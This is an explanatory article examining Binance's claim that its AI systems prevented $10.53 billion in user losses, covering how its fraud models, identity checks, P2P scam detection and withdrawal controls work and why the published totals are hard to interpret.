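# Binance's claim that its AI blocked $10.5 billion in fraud

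## What did Binance announce in May 2026?

Binance is a cryptocurrency exchange, a company through which people buy, sell and store digital money such as Bitcoin. On 11 May 2026 it announced in a blog post that its AI-based security systems had prevented $10.53 billion in losses to its users between January 2025 and March 2026. But its research arm had recently reported in *AI-Powered Crypto Security* that AI is currently about twice as good at exploiting flaws in smart contracts as at detecting them. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain, the shared public ledger on which a cryptocurrency exists.

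Binance Research (2026), which used data as of 29 April, had already reported the $10.53 billion total and the two-to-one ratio. The total received wider press coverage after Binance's blog post of 11 May. That afternoon, The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) also mentioned the ratio, describing it as an earlier Binance Research estimate. Several outlets reported the total and the ratio together, although they are about different crimes.

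### What an exchange holds, and how people lose it

Binance opened in July 2017 and is the largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. In a press release for its ninth anniversary, Binance (2026) reported more than 323 million registered users in over 100 countries. It is a centralised exchange, which means it holds its customers' cryptocurrency and carries out their trades. Whoever controls a private key, a long secret number, can move the coins linked to it. Binance normally holds these keys instead of the customer, who has an account with a balance, a login and the right to request a withdrawal, much as at a bank.

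Coins leave a customer's account only when Binance sends them, so Binance can hold back a withdrawal that looks suspicious. Once the transfer is on the blockchain, the exchange cannot reverse it.

In a scam, a criminal deceives the victim into sending money or giving up access. Some scams happen inside a P2P trade, a direct sale of cryptocurrency between two users in which the buyer pays outside the exchange. The buyer sends the seller a doctored picture of a bank transfer, and the seller releases the coins, believing the money has arrived. Every instruction the exchange receives in such a case is genuine, because the customer gave it.

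An account takeover is a fraud in which a criminal gains control of a customer's account and gives instructions in the customer's place. It often starts with phishing, a fake message or website that tricks people into entering their passwords or codes. It can also start with an AI-made face or voice (a deepfake) that passes the exchange's identity checks, which the industry calls KYC, for "know your customer".

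Attackers can steal from an exchange without any customer making a mistake, by breaking into the company's systems and taking coins it holds for its customers. Using data to late April, Binance Research reported that no major attack on a centralised exchange had succeeded in 2026. But on 29 October thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance itself, according to Exame's *É preciso entender a IA para evitar novos ataques hackers* (2026). Scam victims usually bear their own losses, but Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, said the platform absorbed this one and users lost nothing, in an interview covered by Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*.

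Smart contracts can lose money with no exchange involved. They make up decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which programs replace companies in trading and lending. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw in a program, here usually to take funds. If a lending contract miscalculates what it owes, an attacker who notices can make it pay out the wrong amount, because the contract follows its rules and no staff review its payments. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that smart contracts hold more than $100 billion.

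The code of these contracts is usually public. *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026), a Fortune article written from the perspective of Coinbase, a rival exchange, argues that this removes an advantage defenders normally have. Defenders normally know more about their own systems than attackers do, because they have the code, the logs and the history, and a strong AI model can use that knowledge. In DeFi, the attacker can read the same code as the auditor. BeInCrypto's *AI Is 2x Better at Exploiting Smart Contract Flaws Than Catching Them* adds that AI systems can scan thousands of contracts in minutes at very little cost.

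### Which crimes each claim covers

Binance described the $10.53 billion as user losses from scams and phishing, and the systems behind the figure also look for account takeovers, fake identities and card fraud. The two-to-one ratio instead compares how often AI exploited flaws in code with how often it detected them. It comes from EVMbench, a test built by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited about 72% of the flaws in the test and, by Binance Research's reading, detected only half that share.

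Most of the confusion comes from the word "detection", which Binance Research uses in two senses in the same summary. In the ratio, it means finding a flaw in a program by reading it. When Binance Research credits the company's "enhanced detection" with blocking the $10.53 billion, it means recognising a fraudulent payment, login or chat message. A model can be good at one of these tasks and useless at the other. The short version of the ratio, "2x better at exploitation than detection", also omits the words "smart contract", and The Block repeated that version in a story about scams. The ratio doesn't measure the odds of catching a scammer, but a reader could easily conclude from the short version that Binance had blocked $10.53 billion with the odds two to one against it.

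Binance Research used the ratio to argue that attackers will outgrow defenders unless platforms invest seriously in AI now, and then presented Binance's anti-fraud systems as an example of such investment. This is a reasonable case for spending money on security, but the AI that Binance described mostly monitors customers and payments, while the weakness that EVMbench measured is in reading code.

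### The figures as Binance gave them

A prevented loss is money that a company says its users would have lost had it not stopped or delayed a transaction. BeInCrypto's *AI Is Now Both the Weapon and the Shield* contains the longest extracts from the blog post. In them, Binance said it had prevented $10.53 billion in losses for more than 5.4 million users. It also said it had blacklisted over 36,000 malicious addresses (roughly the blockchain equivalent of account numbers) and was issuing more than 9,600 real-time warnings a day.

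Binance reported that it intercepted 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts and protected $1.98 billion in user funds in the first quarter of 2026 alone. According to Binance Research, the number of attempts had roughly tripled in a year, while the amount protected had grown by 7% and was 30% lower than in the previous quarter. The researchers attributed the quarterly fall to seasonal changes, saying that holidays and heavy consumer spending help scammers.

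Binance attributed the results to more than 100 AI models and more than 24 AI "initiatives". It repeated both counts in a follow-up article, IPS's *The New Front Line of Compliance*, and said there that it spends about $300 million a year on compliance.

The blog post described some of the report's figures differently. Binance Research wrote that the company's own AI models accounted for 57% of risk decisions on payment cards in the first quarter of 2026, up from 41% in the previous quarter. The blog post, as The Block quoted it, said AI "now powers 57% of fraud controls", which is a much broader category, though the 57% is probably the same figure.

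Binance Research compared the company's card fraud rate with an estimated industry benchmark and found a ratio of 1 to 2.86, which makes Binance's rate about 65% lower. The blog post similarly turned this difference into a "60–70% reduction" to which AI had contributed. A company can have a lower fraud rate than its competitors for many reasons, including which customers it gives cards to, and a comparison between firms does not show how much the rate fell after Binance started using AI.

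The blog post also applies the figure of 5.4 million users to the full fifteen months, whereas the report applies it to Binance's fiscal year 2025, which ended in November 2025. Binance gave a separate total of $6.69 billion for that fiscal year.

Binance reported recovered money separately, and the amounts are far smaller. It helped users recover $12.8 million across 48,000 cases in 2025. According to The Block, Binance also said it had confiscated $131 million in illicit funds and processed more than 71,000 formal requests from law enforcement. Unlike the $12.8 million that users got back, the $10.53 billion is an estimate of what they would have lost otherwise. The gap between the two doesn't prove the larger number wrong, since money is much easier to stop than to retrieve.

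Binance had made a similar claim in August 2024, when it announced that its "comprehensive risk management measures" had prevented over $2.4 billion in potential losses for more than 1.2 million users from January to July of that year (Binance, 2024).

### The October update

In the autumn Binance said it had prevented about $4.6 billion in potential losses and protected more than 8 million users in the first half of 2026. *Protegiendo u$s4.600 millones en pérdidas potenciales* (2026), in the Argentine outlet iProUP, reported the figures by 30 September. Binance (2026) followed with an English press release on 8 October, which also reported more than 42,000 blacklisted addresses and more than 14,000 warnings a day. Another release, for India, repeated the figures on 23 October, six days before the theft.

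| Period | Prevented losses, by Binance's account | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2024 | over $2.4 billion | over 1.2 million | Binance |
| Fiscal year to November 2025 | $6.69 billion | 5.4 million | Binance Research |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | $10.53 billion | over 5.4 million (blog post) | Binance Research |
| January to March 2026 | $1.98 billion | – | Binance Research |
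| January to June 2026 | about $4.6 billion | over 8 million | Binance |

Several of these periods overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. For instance, the $10.53 billion and $4.6 billion figures both include the first quarter of 2026.

Binance used broader wording in October than in May, saying its systems cover abnormal trading activity, account takeover attempts, scams and transaction fraud. A fuller Spanish version of the statement, iProfesional's *Protegiendo u$s4.600M*, applies the same list to the half-year figure of $4.6 billion. If that version is right, the figure includes categories that the May announcement, which referred to scams and phishing, did not clearly name.

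Binance also said its models now make 80% to 90% of real-time risk decisions and assist in about 45% of human review workflows. These figures aren't evidence of growth from May's 57%, which seems to have originally been a share of card decisions.

Binance gave separate figures for its wallet business, which serves people who deal with blockchains directly. According to The Lahore Times' *Binance Says AI Blocked $4.6bn In Fraud Losses In Half A Year* (2026), the company said its Wallet Security Center had helped users avoid roughly $540 million in losses and had flagged close to 4.93 million high-risk transactions across 19 networks.

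In the 23 October release, SB Seker, who runs Binance's Asia-Pacific business, said of the totals, "These numbers represent real people whose savings were protected". Binance paid for the release to appear as an advertorial on a newspaper site, with a note that none of the site's journalists had taken part.

### How the press presented the numbers

All of these figures come from Binance. The Binance Research report ends with a disclaimer that gives no warranty of accuracy or reliability. Such disclaimers are standard in financial publications, but this one covers the whole report, including the $10.53 billion figure.

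The Block wrote that Binance "claims" to have saved the money, and cited media reports that the exchange had fired employees for flagging transfers to sanctioned Iran-linked entities, which Binance denies. It also misreported the period as the first two quarters of 2025 instead of the fifteen months to March 2026, which makes the savings look far more concentrated than Binance had said. MGR Online's Thai article *Binance โวระบบ AI สกัดสแกมคริปโตฯ ทุบสถิติ ช่วยเซฟสินทรัพย์นักเทรดกว่า 3.8 แสนล้านบาท* repeated the wrong dates.

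Other outlets changed what the figure measured. The crypto.news headline *Binance leans on 100 AI models to block $10.53B in risky funds* changed prevented user losses to "risky funds", a looser category that could include money no user was about to lose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, used the same phrase in *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026). Its summary, which the OECD marks as AI-generated, presents the figures as fact and attributes the 22.9 million attempts from a single quarter to all fifteen months. The OECD warns that entries in the monitor are not its official view.

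Business Today's promotional feature *AI vs AI* (2026) gives the right dates in its main text but puts them a year too early in its list of questions and answers. It attributes the data to Binance's own reporting at the end.

In May, Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, cautioned that the figures were Binance's own, that "potential losses" meant transactions the company had flagged and blocked, and that the audit trail behind the total was internal. Bitcoinist's *Binance Says AI Security Tools Saved Users From $10 Billion In Fraud* noted that Binance had released no detailed breakdown of the kinds of fraud involved. Five months later, The Lahore Times noted that Binance had not broken down the half-year figures by country, product or type of scam either.

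## How does Binance's AI stop a suspected fraud?

Binance checks customers at the points where money or control of an account can change hands: sign-up, login, a P2P trade, a card payment and a withdrawal. At each point, a model estimates how likely the action is to be fraudulent. Usually the estimate is low and the customer never notices the check. If the estimate is higher, Binance can show a warning, ask for more proof of identity, hold the money temporarily, refuse the transaction or have someone call the customer.

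Most public information about these checks comes from Binance's own engineering posts and press releases. They explain the methods in some detail but include very few error rates, which makes it hard to judge how well the system works.

### From past cases to a risk score

A fraud model learns from past cases that people have labelled as fraudulent or honest. Engineers describe each case with features, which are facts a computer can compare, such as the amount or the device. In an engineering post on fraudulent withdrawals, Binance's example was the time since a customer last logged in or linked a phone to the account. A large withdrawal minutes after someone linked a new phone is more suspicious than the same withdrawal from an account whose settings haven't changed in years.

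During training, an algorithm searches for the combination of features that best separates frauds from honest cases. The trained model can then give any new action a risk score. Someone still has to choose the score that triggers a response. The payments company Antom, for instance, automatically stops transactions that score above 85. Companies usually keep fixed rules alongside the model. One example rule in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, a guide for businesses that take payments through Stripe, requests extra authentication from new customers.

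Fraud models go out of date faster than most because fraudsters change their methods. Binance engineers described a feedback loop that retrains the models on recent cases, and monitoring that detects when incoming data no longer resembles the training data. They also restrict each training example to what Binance knew at the time. If the examples included information learned later, such as the victim's complaint, the model would do very well in testing but fail on live transactions, where nobody has complained yet.

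### Sign-up and login

New customers must first prove who they are. Binance compares the customer's face with the identity on the account, and a liveness test checks that a living person is in front of the camera. According to Ping Identity, which sells such tests, a neural network trained on real and fraudulent images checks for odd lighting, distorted pixels and traces of a screen or printed page, then outputs a confidence score.

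This works against a mask or a photo held up to the camera. Criminals can also bypass the camera by feeding a deepfake directly into the software, which requires separate tests to detect. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) advises identity-check providers to invest in both kinds of test. According to Binance Research, attackers have moved from physical masks to still photos and then to deepfake video and face swaps, and about 80% of attacks on Binance involve some identity fraud.

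Specialists at Binance still review the higher-risk identity cases. The company says AI has made its identity checks up to 100 times more efficient, though iProfesional's version of the October statement limits this to "specific workflows". The figure measures how many cases staff get through, not how many fakes they miss. The checks also differ between countries. In Japan, Binance hired an outside company, Liquid, to do them, according to Biometric Update's *Crypto platform Binance chooses Liquid for biometric KYC checks in Japan*.

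At login, Binance mainly tries to establish whether the person with the password is the customer, by looking at the device, location, internet address and patterns such as repeated failed attempts. If these look unfamiliar, it asks for a one-time code or another check. When the signs of a takeover are strong, it can log out every device at once, which removes the thief and gives the owner time to change the password.

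### A P2P trade that looks normal

Suppose the customer now sells some coins to a stranger. Binance holds the coins in escrow until the customer confirms that the money has arrived, but the payment never passes through Binance.

The movement of coins is a poor guide to fraud in P2P trades, because the seller releases the coins to the buyer in both an honest sale and a scam. Binance Research says the flow of funds can look normal, and the fraud becomes visible only when that flow is combined with the chat and the users' behaviour. It didn't measure how much these other signals help, but it is hard to see how a system could catch a fake payment without them.

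Binance uses several models on the same trade. According to iProfesional, a conventional machine learning model scores the order, computer vision checks pictures of payments, and language-processing models search the chat for scam messages. Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose kind behind chatbots, interpret what the sender wants and find scam text hidden in images.

One warning sign in the chat is pressure on the seller to release the coins before the payment arrives. Another, according to Binance's *From Detection to Recovery*, is a suggestion to continue the trade outside the platform. But scams are so rare that Binance initially had too few examples to train on. Binance (2023) tried repeating the scam messages, removing some of the ordinary ones and giving the scams more weight in training. None of these worked well enough, because the few real examples didn't vary much.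 The engineers then used openly available LLMs, including LLaMa 2, to rephrase real scam messages and invent similar ones, and trained their classifiers on the enlarged set.

They judged this the most effective approach but published no accuracy figures. A classifier trained on invented messages may end up better at recognising the style of the LLM that wrote them than at recognising real scammers.

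The same post shows that the early models did more customer service than fraud prevention. They had helped stop "well over 2,000" potential scams and automatically completed 212,000 orders for sellers who needed help releasing their coins.

The image checks are meant to detect doctored proof of payment. Binance (2024) reported that its users sent more than 250,000 images a day, though not all of them were payment proofs. Software reads the text in an image and compares the date, amount, names and transaction number with Binance's information about the order. Other models check for traces of editing or search earlier images for a near-identical copy, because some scammers send the same genuine receipt to many victims. Binance said the search for copies alone stopped hundreds of scam attempts a day.

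When a picture looks highly suspicious, the system sends a chat message telling the seller to log into their payment account and check it before releasing anything. The seller could have discovered the fraud without AI by looking at their bank balance, so the system mainly helps by prompting them to look in time.

### Card payments and withdrawals

Card payments need the fastest answer because the customer is waiting at a till or checkout page. Binance has written little about how its card models work, though they made more than half of its card risk decisions in early 2026. Stripe's *AI for fraud detection* describes a comparable system that scores each payment in milliseconds, using hundreds of signals that include the device and purchase history. A payment that looks ordinary on its own can still stand out because it doesn't fit the cardholder's habits. The system can then approve the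 payment, decline it or ask for more authentication.

A withdrawal to an outside address is Binance's last chance to intervene, and these withdrawals also involve the largest sums. Binance said it prevented $2.4 billion in losses in the first seven months of 2024, about 45% of which came from withdrawals it linked to suspected scams.

Binance has published separate scales of responses for account takeovers and scams. Lifestyle and Tech's *Binance’s 8-Level Defense Against Account Takeovers* (2026) reprints the company's account of the takeover scale, and Binance (2024) describes the scam scale.

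| Level | Suspected account takeover | Suspected scam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alerts by email and in the app | Pop-up warning |
| 2 | One-time password | Questionnaire about the situation |
| 3 | Extra checks for a new device or location | Alert about a risky receiving address |
| 4 | Passkey, a login key tied to the device | Freeze on small suspicious sums, and contact with the customer |
| 5 | Face check | No withdrawals for one hour |
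| 6 | Logout on all devices | No withdrawals for 24 hours |
| 7 | Refusal of one withdrawal | Chat with support staff |
| 8 | Pause on all withdrawals | Voice call from support staff |

The two scales differ because a takeover involves a thief posing as the customer, while in a scam the real customer makes the transfer. Most of the steps against a takeover require better proof of identity, which a thief should find hard to give. A scam victim can easily give that proof, so the scam scale consists mostly of questions, delays and conversations.

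Binance has since added a ninth level against scams. The company made more than 36,000 voice calls to potential victims in 2025, 20% more than the year before, and sent over 110,000 customised alerts to vulnerable groups such as elderly users. If a customer ignores the warnings, Binance can use a 24-hour "safety net" to freeze money sent to a flagged account. In May 2026, it also introduced a time lock that lets customers block withdrawals from their own accounts, in case someone tries to force them to make a transfer.

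An early attack on Binance shows how the withdrawal checks work. Thieves phished customers' passwords, used the victims' accounts to trade a minor coin called viacoin, and immediately tried to withdraw the proceeds. Trend Micro's *Large-Scale Heist of Cryptocurrency Exchange Binance Fails* reports that the risk system detected the unusual trading and that Binance soon halted all withdrawals. Binance froze 31 accounts in which the thieves had deposited viacoins, so the thieves lost money. Some of the phished customers also lost money, because their accounts had traded with uninvolved users and Binance couldn't reverse those trades.

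### How Strategy Factory builds rules

Many of the rules behind these checks come from Strategy Factory, a tool Binance built for its fraud analysts. Each rule is a list of conditions, and the system flags any transaction that meets all of them. Analysts used to choose the conditions by reading cases and making educated guesses, which is slow when there are thousands of possible features.

Binance's *Strategy Factory* (2025) explains how the tool automates this. Its basic method, Split, builds one rule at a time. It tries every available condition, keeps the one that contributes most to the analysts' goal, and repeats this to find the next. The goal can be to catch more fraud or raise fewer false alarms. The result is short enough for an analyst to read and correct.

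Split can also miss a better combination of conditions, because the condition that looks best at the first step may rule it out. A single rule will also miss frauds that follow a different pattern. A second method, FIT, runs Split many times. After each run, it removes the frauds that the new rule caught from the data, so that the next rule targets the rest. It also leaves out a random part of the data each time, which makes the rules more varied.

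Analysts can restrict the rules the tool produces, for instance by requiring a minimum amount or limiting a rule to certain countries. They can also give it an old rule to improve. The tool then adjusts the thresholds or adds conditions, and keeps the changes that help.

Binance illustrates this with a table of ten fruits, three of which stand for frauds that the existing controls miss. The old rule, "pick anything red", selects two fruits, including one target, for a recall of about 33% and a precision of 50%. The improved rule, which selects red or purple fruits above a certain sweetness, picks four, including all three targets, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 75%.

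Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real cases. By that definition, the new rule's precision is actually 100%, because the analysts also want to catch the fourth fruit, a red apple. Binance counts it as a mistake only because other controls already catch it. More importantly, a fair test would use new cases, but Binance scores the rule on the same ten fruits that produced it, which makes any rule look better than it is.

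Binance reports that, in real use, Strategy Factory cut the time for investigating suspicious logins by 25%, and its rules produced more than a quarter of all risk detections in the scam checks on withdrawals. Binance also says Strategy Factory raised the system's "lifting standard" by 60%, but doesn't define the term. None of these figures measures recall or precision, and a rule can produce many detections by flagging too much.

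### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms are hard to avoid because fraud is rare. Fraud typically makes up 0.05% to 0.3% of transactions, according to AlgoMaster, a tutorial site for engineers.

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 withdrawals, or 0.1%, are fraudulent, and a model has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of honest withdrawals. It catches 900 frauds, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest withdrawals. Only 900 of its 10,890 alarms are real, so its precision is about 8%, and it flags about eleven honest withdrawals for every fraud it catches.

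In general, if p is the share of fraud, r the recall and f the share of honest transactions that the model wrongly flags:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When fraud is this rare, precision depends mostly on how often the model wrongly flags honest people. In the example, raising recall to 100% increases precision only to about 9%. Cutting the share of honest people wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% instead increases it to 47%.

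Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. The model in the example is right about 99% of the time, but a model that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time and stop no fraud.

Companies don't always report such figures carefully. Binance Research says Mastercard reduced false positives by "up to 200%", which is impossible in the ordinary sense of the words, since a 100% reduction would leave none.

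This arithmetic is the main reason for a graduated response. If every alarm led to a frozen account, the model in the example would lock out 9,990 honest customers to catch 900 thieves. The same model becomes quite useful if an alarm leads only to a second check. Suppose that check stops 90% of the flagged frauds and 5% of the flagged honest customers. It would then block 810 frauds and about 500 honest withdrawals, raising precision from 8% to 62%. However, 90 more frauds would get through, and all 9,990 honest customers would have to spend a minute on the extra step.

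A company can use mild measures at low risk scores, where most alarms are false, and save severe ones for high scores. For example, slides from a Coinbase (2017) talk show that the exchange had switched from banning users above a certain risk score to using the score to set how much each user could buy.

### Customers stopped by mistake

Binance has apparently never published how often it stops honest customers. It came closest in its October statement, where it said that the system automatically marks a model for retraining when the model's false positive rate exceeds an acceptable limit. Binance must therefore measure or at least estimate this rate, but the statement gives neither the rate nor the limit.

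Other organisations do publish such numbers. The Singapore Government Developer Portal's *rMSE* reports precision and recall above 90% for a government tool that looks for scam websites. Binance's task is harder in some ways. Scammers could learn something from very detailed figures, but they would probably learn little from an overall rate of wrongly blocked withdrawals.

Customers can appeal, and Binance said in 2024 that those it had flagged as at risk could do so through channels ranging from fully automated to manual. IPS reports roughly 1.28 million user appeals across 2025 and into 2026, but it mentions coins sent by mistake in the same sentence, so many of the appeals may be requests to recover those coins. The figure therefore can't show whether Binance wrongly froze many accounts or few.

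Some evidence suggests that honest customers found Binance's procedures difficult. MEXC's *Binance cuts direct exposure to illicit crypto funds by 96% since 2023* (2026) reports that Binance cut its enhanced due diligence, the deeper background check for riskier customers, from 14 steps to 4, and that approvals then rose by nearly 50%. Either the old process had been turning away many acceptable customers or the new one is less strict, and the figures don't show which.

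When a user reports a scam, Binance's AI analyses the report instantly, and the company can freeze the suspected account within seconds. This speed is sensible because scammers usually move stolen money at once, but it also means that an honest person could lose access to their account before any employee has looked at the case.

### What people still decide

In October, Binance said that its models "make" 80% to 90% of real-time risk decisions. A few months earlier, in the IPS article, it had said that AI systems "support" more than 80% of decision workflows, which could include cases where a person decides after seeing a model's score. The stronger verb may reflect a real change or only more confident wording.

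The percentage also depends on what counts as a decision. Most transactions are honest, and letting one through is presumably a decision too. In the example of 1,000,000 withdrawals, the model raised alarms on about 1% of them. Even if employees had reviewed every alarm, the AI would still have made 99% of the decisions. The 80% to 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how many customers a machine blocks without human involvement. The Spanish version of the statement gives the same figure under the heading "machines filter, humans decide", which makes sense only if filtering counts as deciding.

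Binance says its analysts set the thresholds, review unusual cases and retrain the models when new scams appear. Setting thresholds is probably the most important of these jobs, because a threshold determines how many honest customers the company is willing to inconvenience to stop one more fraud, and a model can't settle that from data. Staff also handle most conversations with customers who may be in the middle of a scam because, according to Binance Research, talking to a person gets through to panicked customers better than text does.

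LLMs seem to have a smaller role than the word "AI" might suggest. Conventional machine learning turns a list of features into a score, which suits payments and logins because it is fast and needs little computing power. LLMs are useful when the evidence is language, such as P2P chats. Binance also has a model that combines transaction records with users' written reports of scams. According to The AZB's *Binance AI Systems Protect 8 Million Users and Prevent $4.6 Billion*, the company uses its own models for risks specific to its platform and outside AI models for broader reasoning tasks. As of July 2025, Strategy Factory did not yet use LLMs to tune its rules, though Binance planned to add them.

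### The phishing simulations

Binance Research wrote that the company's "simulation technique" had cut the phishing rate from 3.2% to 0.4%. The sentence appears in a passage about protecting users, so a reader could easily think that far fewer customers now fall for phishing.

The figure almost certainly refers to employees. In their year-end letter, *From Frontier to Everyone* (2025), Binance's co-CEOs Yi He and Richard Teng attributed the same drop to the Red Team, staff who attack the company's own defences as practice. They called the number a "phishing failure rate" and said the improvement had made "our organization" more resilient to deception. In a phishing drill, a company sends its staff fake phishing messages and counts how many fall for them.

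These drills matter because a criminal who fools the right employee may not need to get past the customer checks. After the October theft, Coin Bureau noted that strong account controls can't prevent failures at the exchange itself.

The drop is hard to interpret because the failure rate depends heavily on how convincing the fake messages are, and Binance hasn't said whether the later ones were as convincing as the earlier ones. In a Singapore drill covered by CFOtech Asia, the share of recipients who clicked also fell, from 17% to 7.4% a year later, but only some of the companies took part both times.

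A more careful experiment found that phishing training had almost no effect. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a study of 19,500 employees at the university's health system. Researchers assigned the training at random and sent ten kinds of phishing email over eight months. Training reduced the likelihood of clicking by only 2%. Binance's programme may be better, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether its staff were better prepared or its tests were easier.

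A 0.4% failure rate still leaves some risk. IPS reports that Binance has about 1,500 compliance staff, around a quarter of its workforce, which implies roughly 6,000 employees. If every employee received one test message, about 24 would fail, compared with about 190 at the earlier rate.

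## What does the $10.5 billion count?

The $10.53 billion is the value of activity that Binance judged suspicious and acted on, sometimes by blocking a transaction and sometimes perhaps only by warning the customer. The total is therefore closer to the amount Binance flagged than to the amount customers would have lost. Binance's other published figures are enough to check the total for consistency and to show how heavily it depends on definitions, but not to calculate the losses Binance prevented.

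### Adding up the periods

Binance Research reported $6.69 billion for the fiscal year ending in November 2025 and $1.98 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which add up to $8.67 billion. The only month missing is December 2025, so it must account for the remaining $1.86 billion.

The implied December figure of about $1.86 billion is a lot for one month. Binance Research reported that the first-quarter figure was 30% below the previous quarter's, which puts October to December 2025 at about $2.83 billion ($1.98 billion divided by 0.7). December would then make up about two thirds of the quarter, leaving only $0.97 billion for October and November together.

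The jump is bigger if the fiscal year lasted the usual twelve months. It would then have begun in December 2024, which the $10.53 billion doesn't cover, so the December 2025 figure would have to be higher by the amount Binance prevented in December 2024. Binance reported $2.4 billion for January to July 2024 and, according to Coinspeaker's *Binance Released 2024 End-of-Year Report*, $4.2 billion for the whole year, so the last five months averaged about $0.36 billion each. Using that average as a rough estimate for December 2024, the December 2025 figure rises to about $2.2 billion, while those for October and November 2025 fall to about $0.3 billion each.

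December may really have been exceptional. Binance Research attributed the high fourth quarter to holidays and heavy consumer spending, both of which are typical of December. A few very large blocked withdrawals could also have raised the month's total. But Binance mentioned no such event, and its later figures show nothing similar, averaging about $0.77 billion a month in the first half of 2026.

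The other possibility is that the two totals use different definitions. The growth rates in the report make it possible to reconstruct the quarters behind the $10.53 billion:

| Period | Prevented losses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | about $1.85 billion | 7% growth over the following year |
| April to September 2025 | about $3.87 billion ($1.94 billion a quarter) | what remains of the total |
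| October to December 2025 | about $2.83 billion | 30% fall in the next quarter |
| January to March 2026 | $1.98 billion | stated |

These quarterly totals look unremarkable, apart from a high fourth quarter in 2025. If Binance prevented the same amount in each month of that quarter, its total for January to November 2025 would be about $7.6 billion, 14% more than the $6.69 billion it reported for the fiscal year. A slightly wider definition, or a later revision that added cases, would remove most or all of the December spike. Either seems more likely than a December total several times as large as those of October and November. Binance could settle the question by publishing monthly totals.

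The growth in prevented losses depends on which series is used. A Binance release from January 2026, which The Wire carried, gave the $6.69 billion as the figure for 2025, without mentioning a fiscal year. By that figure, prevented losses grew by 59% from 2024. The quarterly series gives $8.55 billion for calendar 2025, more than double the 2024 figure.

In December 2025, Binance said it had prevented about $10 billion in potential fraud losses over two and a half years, according to *바이낸스 “100억달러 잠재적 사기 피해 예방…750만명 보호* (유, 2025). Five months later, it announced a slightly larger sum, $10.5 billion, for a period half as long. The $10 billion was probably a rounded or older number, because Binance's figures for 2024 and fiscal 2025 already add up to $10.9 billion without the last months of 2023.

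### Stopped or only warned

The most useful definition comes from Binance's review of its anti-scam work in 2025. The company attributed $3.9 billion of the $6.69 billion to scams and the rest to other fraud, including account takeovers and bank transfer fraud. Binance therefore classified about 42% of the fiscal-year figure as fraud other than scams, but it described the later $10.53 billion total as losses from scams and phishing. Some account takeovers start with phishing, which may explain part of the difference.

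According to the review, the $3.9 billion covers activity that Binance's staff considered high-risk, whether they blocked the transaction or only "issued warnings to users". Under that definition, if a customer clicked through a warning and sent $5,000 to a scammer, Binance could still count the $5,000 as a prevented loss.

Binance knows that customers click through its alerts. The same review urges them not to, and says the 24-hour freeze on payments to flagged accounts protects those who do. Binance may remove such cases before it calculates the total, but it hasn't said so. A shorter post on its site repeats the $3.9 billion figure without the definition. In May, Unchained explained "potential losses" as flagged and blocked transactions, which is narrower than Binance's own definition.

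A year earlier, the company had reported a much smaller number. In its end-of-year report on the same anti-scam programme, Binance (2024) put prevented losses at just over $129 million. The 2025 figure is thirty times as large, but most of the other figures in the two reports barely changed or went down:

| Binance's anti-scam programme | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented scam losses | over $129 million | over $3.9 billion |
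| Money recovered for users | $9.1 million | over $12.8 million |
| Calls to potential victims | 30,000 | over 36,000 |
| Alerts or pop-up warnings a day | over 15,000 | over 9,600 |
| Malicious addresses blacklisted | 47,000 | over 36,000 |

The alerts may not be exactly the same kind in both years, but Binance almost certainly changed what it counted. It is unlikely to have stopped thirty times as much money with 20% more calls, fewer warnings and fewer blacklisted addresses.

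The 2024 figures are also inconsistent. In August, Binance attributed over $1.1 billion of the losses it had prevented in seven months to withdrawals linked to suspected scams. In December, it reported $129 million for the full year, less than an eighth as much. The smaller figure may have included only cases that the programme's staff had handled or confirmed, but the December report doesn't define it. The choice of definition can apparently change the total by a factor of eight or more, far more than any likely improvement in the AI.

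Definitions have also affected another statistic Binance promotes, its low exposure to criminal funds. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported that those figures left out cyber heists and ransomware.

### What an attempt is

Binance said it intercepted 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026, 209% more than a year earlier. The money it protected grew by only 7%. These growth rates imply that it intercepted about 7.4 million attempts and protected $1.85 billion in the first quarter of 2025.

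The amount protected per attempt therefore fell from about $250 to $86 in a year. It was about $190 in the fourth quarter of 2025, so most of the fall happened in the last three months.

Criminals may have switched to larger numbers of smaller scams, since an AI program can write and send thousands of messages for almost nothing. Or Binance may have started counting more things as attempts, including many that involved no money.

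Judging by the number of warnings, most attempts probably never got as far as a payment. Binance intercepted about 250,000 attempts a day in the first quarter but issued only about 14,000 real-time warnings a day in the first half of the year, or one for every 18 attempts. The rest must have ended without one, for instance because a filter removed a message or a login failed. If only 1% of the attempts involved a payment, the average payment would have been about $8,600, and the $86 average per attempt would not describe a typical scam or victim.

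Automated spam can greatly increase counts of attempts. Binance's wallet business, which reports separately, filtered about 206 million spam transfers in the first half of 2026, according to The Lahore Times. These transfers are typically tiny or worthless and cost the sender very little. Judging by Binance's wording, the 22.9 million doesn't include them, but they show why a count of attempts is a poor measure of harm.

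The number of protected users has a similar problem. Binance reported about $2,000 in prevented losses per protected user for the first seven months of 2024, $1,500 for 2024 as a whole, $1,240 for fiscal 2025 and $575 for the first half of 2026. The May blog post hid this decline by pairing the fifteen-month total with the fiscal-year figure of 5.4 million users, which gives $1,950 per user.

By the first half of 2026, Binance said it had protected more than 8 million users. At 14,000 real-time warnings a day, it would have issued only about 2.5 million in that time, so most of those users can't have received one, and many may not have known that Binance had protected them.

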